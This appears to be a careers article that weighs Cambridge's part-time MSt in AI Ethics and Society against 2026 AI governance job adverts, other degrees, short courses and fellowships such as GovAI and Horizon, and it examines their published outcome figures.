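A fairer test would compare MSt graduates with applicants who narrowly missed a place or turned one down. The two groups would have had similar experience and ambitions when they applied, so a large difference in their later jobs would be much better evidence that the course helped than testimonials are. Cambridge knows who these applicants were, but would have to ask them what they did next.

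Until someone does this, applicants could ask the course directors how many students in a recent cohort hoped to change careers, and how many had done so a year or two after finishing. They could also search a professional networking site for people who list the degree, and compare each person's job just before enrolling with their current one. It would be worth writing to a few who wanted to move into governance but are still in their old jobs, since universities are unlikely to feature them.

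## What the course teaches, compared with the work and with other ways in

Even without figures on what graduates go on to do, applicants can compare the MSt's modules with the jobs they want. Job advertisements from 2026 show roughly what employers expect people to do. The few discussed here can't represent the whole market, and employers often hire someone who doesn't meet every listed requirement.

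### Responsible AI work in companies

In July 2026 the bank HSBC advertised for someone to steer AI projects through internal approval. According to HSBC's *AI Governance Lead* (2026), this person works between the teams that build AI and the legal, risk and compliance staff who review it. The lead helps assess each proposed use of AI, including its purpose, effect on customers and staff, fairness, privacy and security. The lead also keeps an inventory of AI uses and a log of decisions, and prepares papers for senior committees.

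The MSt covers much of this. The Ethical and Societal Challenges module covers privacy, fairness and accountability, and the Governing AI module includes methods of ethical impact assessment, which resemble HSBC's reviews. A graduate should be able to explain how a lending model might treat some customers unfairly and what to ask the team that built it.

The main gap between the course and the work is in controls. HSBC wants someone who understands control design (deciding what checks a project must pass) and audit readiness (keeping records that would satisfy an auditor). Neither is among the topics in the University of Cambridge's *MSt in AI Ethics and Society*. A student could partly fill the gap with a dissertation on how banks decide which uses of AI need senior approval, especially if an employer let them interview staff.

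HSBC lists no degree requirement, but it wants experience in AI governance or a related field such as technology risk or compliance. The MSt would therefore be more useful to a compliance officer who knows little about AI than to a recent philosophy graduate who has never worked in a regulated company.

Lloyds Banking Group's *Responsible AI Strategic Enablement Lead*, a post paying at least £92,701, requires a doctorate in AI or a related field, or the equivalent, along with significant industry experience and knowledge of Google's cloud tools. The MSt would not be enough for that. It is a better match for Work in Charities' *AI Governance Manager*, who writes policies, keeps incident logs and assesses ethical risks in a small data protection and compliance team.

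Some employers prefer candidates with a professional certificate. For its *Data & AI Governance Manager* role, the consultancy Kubrick favours candidates with the AI Governance Professional certificate (AIGP) from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), or certification in ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Hays lists the AIGP as desirable for its *AI Governance Lead* role. A certificate alone isn't enough for either employer, as Kubrick also wants more than five years in consulting and Hays wants a proven record in complex, regulated organisations. For a data protection officer with that experience, the AIGP is probably a better first step than a master's, because these employers ask for it by name.

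### Policy work in government

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) advertised a junior post on AI and society in June 2026, paying £36,735 to £43,020. The advert, *Policy Advisor*, lists two possible roles. One supports the government's plans for AI assurance, and the other organises work with outside groups on subjects such as deepfakes and labelling AI-generated content. Both involve dealing with industry and other departments, and the assurance role also includes drafting briefings and helping to manage contracts.

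The Governing AI module prepares students well for the content of this job, because they compare and criticise policies from around the world. Deepfakes would also make a good dissertation topic, since the department was planning a consultation on them. But the published module descriptions don't mention briefings, parliamentary procedure or contract management, which people usually learn on the job.

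Applicants may not need the degree. DSIT's essential criteria are analysis, clear writing, working with others and coping with a fast pace, and it accepts evidence of these from any sector. It lists exposure to AI only as desirable. An MSt graduate would have plenty to write about in the 750-word personal statement, but so would a teacher who had led a school's policy on chatbots. The department also can't sponsor visas for this post, so an overseas graduate would already need the right to work in Britain.

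Regulators are hiring too. In July 2026 the European Commission invited applications for about 40 jobs enforcing the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, during 2027. The roles listed in the Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) include AI auditing specialists, social scientists who can study AI's effects on society, and foresight experts. The MSt's Theories and Methods module touches on the social sciences and foresight but is unlikely to make anyone a specialist.

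For its legal officers, the Commission accepts a master's in law with two years' relevant experience or a bachelor's in law with three, so the master's replaces one year of experience. An MSt in AI ethics wouldn't count as a law degree. All the posts are in Brussels, depend on the 2027 budget and are open only to EU citizens. Initial contracts last one year and can be extended up to six.

### Research on frontier AI

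The MSt differs most from the work in technical safety research. In 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute sought researchers and engineers to study whether tests of advanced models remain reliable, for example when a model can detect that it is being tested. The institute's job listing, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, requires scientists to have hands-on research experience with large language models and be able to code machine-learning experiments. Applicants must also be able to supervise AI agents and check their work.

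Some of the institute's requirements do suit people from the humanities. Its scientists have to write concise research proposals, spot flawed arguments and "poke holes in safety claims". An MSt student could practise these skills in a dissertation on a developer's safety case, which is a written argument that a model is safe enough to use. That would help someone who can already code, but it wouldn't replace coding experience. The institute also asks for a record of good public work, which can include blog posts, and counts training through a programme such as MATS in an applicant's favour.

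The institute also employs people who don't do technical research. DSIT's advert for a *Strategy Lead* there, with a salary of £54,415, lists a background in national security or in science, technology or AI policy. An MSt graduate who already works in one of these areas would have a much better chance at this job than at the research post.

The MSt arguably underprepares people for frontier AI safety. Safety is one of seven areas in the Ethical and Societal Challenges module. If the teachers divided its roughly 40 hours of residential teaching equally, safety would get about six hours, and the other modules might add a little more. That is enough time to introduce the subject, but not to teach students how to judge whether a developer has tested a model properly.

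Far more organisations use AI than build frontier models. Banks, hospitals and councils all have to decide which systems to buy and who is responsible when one fails, and the MSt's focus on privacy, fairness and accountability suits those decisions well. Preparing people for this kind of work was also closer to what the course's founders wanted. Applicants who want to work on catastrophic risks should expect to learn most of what they need elsewhere.

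A published outline doesn't show exactly what is taught, though. "Safety" could cover anything from faulty medical software to AI systems that escape human control. Before applying, someone interested in frontier AI should ask the course directors for the safety reading list and the titles of recent dissertations. Several dissertations on model testing or frontier regulation would suggest that its staff can supervise such work.

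### What the MPhil offers instead

The full-time MPhil covers much more of the frontier material, judging by the topics published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. These topics include testing what models can do, catastrophic and existential risks, forecasting, and competition between great powers. Students can combine electives and essay topics into their own "stream", and one suggested example is AI safety and governance.

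The teaching methods are also closer to policy work. Students take part in simulated international negotiations on AI and exercises on organisational crises, then discuss what happened. They argue different sides of current controversies and work in small teams. A civil servant preparing for talks with another government would probably get more from a simulated negotiation than from another essay.

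The MPhil doesn't train technical researchers either. Its recommended technical module "builds intuition" for how AI systems work, well short of the coding the AI Security Institute wants. Some of the apparent difference between the MPhil and the MSt may also come from the MPhil's longer and more detailed description. But anyone who wants to work on frontier AI and can afford nine months without a full-time job should look at the MPhil before the MSt.

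### Other degrees, short courses and fellowships

The nearest part-time alternative is the MA in AI, Ethics and Society at Birkbeck, a London university that teaches mainly in the evening. Home students starting in October 2027 will pay £5,835 a year, or about £11,670 over two years if the fee doesn't rise in the second. That is less than half the probable Cambridge fee, and the government's master's loan could cover it. Optional modules such as Regulating Technology, Algorithms and the Law, and an introduction to the programming language Python would fill some of the gaps in the MSt.

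Birkbeck's part-time students attend one or two evenings a week, so they need to live within reach of London. People who need a student visa can't study there part-time, whereas Cambridge lets them visit for the residentials. Birkbeck is also less prestigious than Cambridge, though that matters less to someone whose employer already values their experience.

Edinburgh's degree is easier to take from a distance. According to the Centre for Technomoral Futures' *MSc in Data and AI Ethics 2025-26 Entry*, students can study part-time over two or three years, remotely, in person or both. They can also register for a shorter certificate or diploma.

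Purdue University's *AI Management and Policy*, a track within an American master's in AI, is entirely online and requires no programming. Purdue says it prepares students for AI governance and policymaking, but its example jobs include IT director, financial analyst and database administrator, and none is in policy. Applicants who want to work while studying should check how long the track takes part-time.

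BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* is a much smaller commitment. The course takes about 40 hours, spread over six days or six weeks, including about 12 hours of live discussion. Its outline includes exercises in writing briefings and arguing against one's own position, and a unit on rival proposals for governing AI. The price is unlikely to deter anyone if students can pay what they want, as they could for BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance*.

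Fellowships pay people to do the work. In the *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, fellows spend three months at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, researching a topic of their choice with a supervisor. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* is for people who don't want a traditional research job, and partners such as the AI Security Institute have proposed some of its projects.

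The Horizon Fellowship places people in American federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Applicants without policy experience were welcome under the 2027 call, which is reproduced in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal* (2026).

| Programme | Length | Cost or pay | Format | Admission | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
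| Cambridge MSt | 22 months, part-time | Probably £28,512 for home students | Four weeks in Cambridge, otherwise online | 2.1 or relevant experience | Coursework equivalent to 15,500 words, and a 15,000-word dissertation |
| Birkbeck MA | Two years, part-time | About £11,670 home, £21,780 overseas | Evening classes in London | 2:2 or relevant experience | Essays, quizzes, case studies and a 12,000-word dissertation |
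| Edinburgh MSc | Two or three years, part-time | – | Remote, in person or both | – | – |
| Purdue University master's track | 30 credit hours | – | Online | No coding needed | Includes practical projects |
| BlueDot Impact governance course | Six days or six weeks | Pay what you want for an earlier version | Live discussions and reading | No earlier course needed | Briefings and other exercises |
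| GovAI research fellowship | Three months, full-time | Pays £12,000 | In person in London | Written application, reasoning test, work test and interview | A report, article or blog post |
| Horizon Fellowship | Six or 12 months, full-time | Base salary of $78,000 to over $190,000 | A post in Washington | Written questions, interviews and work test | Policy work for the host |

A dash marks a detail to confirm with the university.

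The fellowships are far better value for anyone who gets in and can take the time. But they are full-time, so most people would have to leave a job or negotiate leave, though GovAI sometimes makes other arrangements for exceptional senior candidates. Applications for both 2027 programmes in the table have closed. Horizon also has a virtual Career Accelerator for people, including mid-career professionals, who need money and contacts during a three- to 12-month move into AI policy (La Follette School, *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)*, 2026).

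### Published results

GovAI accepts only 0.5% of applicants to its fellowship, according to its *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*. For a cohort of 45, that implies about 9,000 applications. Cambridge has four applicants for each place, which makes it about 50 times less selective. Few people can therefore treat the fellowship as a simple substitute for the MSt.

Around 90% of GovAI's fellows said that the fellowship was much more valuable for their long-term careers than what they would otherwise have done. Alumni who answered a survey estimated that it had raised their impact on AI governance by around 40%. Both figures rely on people's guesses about what would have happened without the fellowship, and those who benefited most may have been the most likely to reply.

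Horizon reports an outcome that is easier to check, with over 90% of its alumni moving into full-time policy or government jobs after the fellowship, according to Binghamton University's copy of the call. The numbers are fairly small. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship* reports just over 80 placements since 2022, with 35 more people joining in 2026. Selection probably explains part of this success, because Horizon chooses people who already have expertise and want policy careers. Still, its fellows spend months inside a policy organisation, gaining the direct experience that MATS Research found many governance candidates lacked.

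BlueDot Impact's headline figure is harder to interpret. It says that 25% of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months of a course, and that it has more than 10,000 alumni. If that rate held for all of them, at least 2,500 would have found such roles, yet BlueDot also says that only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well. Either its graduates make up a large part of the field, or "impactful" includes many jobs outside it.

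For an older, more detailed study, *2022 AI alignment course impact*, BlueDot Impact staff looked up 342 people who had received places on a course about making AI systems do what people intend. The number working on AI safety rose from 18 when BlueDot accepted them to 123, or more than a third, by the time of the study.

Of the 105 additional people, 85 already wanted a career in AI safety when they applied. The other 20 had expressed no such interest, and BlueDot believes most of them would not have entered the field without the course. Those 20 are about 6% of the 342. Counting only them gives a more cautious estimate of the course's effect than the rise from 18 to 123, but it leaves out anyone the course helped to enter the field sooner.

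BlueDot spent roughly £440 per student on the course. Even if it changed the careers of only those 20 people, that is about £7,500 per career changed, around a quarter of the fees one home student will probably pay Cambridge. But the course was about AI alignment, and BlueDot had no comparison group, so a governance course today may not get the same results.

An evaluation specialist who examined 17 training programmes, including BlueDot and MATS, criticised the whole field on these grounds. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* accepts that programmes may be reluctant to spend time on evaluation while AI is advancing quickly, but argues that they could study past participants cheaply. GovAI and Cambridge could both start by following up applicants who narrowly missed a place.

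### Combining a degree with a fellowship

Michael Bennett came to AI governance from academic philosophy. Bennett completed a doctorate in political philosophy in 2017 and lectured in philosophy at Nottingham Trent University from 2019 to 2024. In 2025 Bennett joined SPAR, a part-time research programme in AI safety, and studied when developers should have to report safety problems. A winter fellowship at GovAI followed, and GovAI's *Team* page now lists Bennett as a research manager.

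Bennett moved into AI governance in only a year or two, but already had a decade of academic research on how democratic institutions can hold powerful organisations to account. That work transferred easily to questions about AI companies. GovAI also considers research and teaching experience useful in its research managers, and Bennett, a former lecturer, had both. An MSt graduate with one dissertation would have much less experience, so Bennett's case is better evidence for short research programmes than for master's degrees.

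According to 80,000 Hours, many policy fellowships require an advanced degree, though some accept people with only a first degree. GovAI has no strict degree requirement but expects its strongest applicants to have relevant graduate study, research experience or professional experience. The MSt could give an accountant or engineer with no background in policy or research relevant graduate study and a substantial piece of writing.

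Horizon gives a master's less weight. People normally qualify as full fellows with three years of relevant work or a doctorate. Someone with a new master's and little experience would usually be a junior fellow. Junior fellowships last six months and only offer think tank placements. Most MSt students have worked for more than three years, but they would need to show that their experience was relevant.

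A short course can also come before a degree. BlueDot's part-time course takes six weeks, so someone could finish it before Cambridge's deadline of 25 February 2027 if a suitable cohort is running. It would give them some evidence of the commitment that Cambridge asks for, and perhaps a better dissertation proposal. They might also find out before paying for a master's that they don't enjoy the subject.
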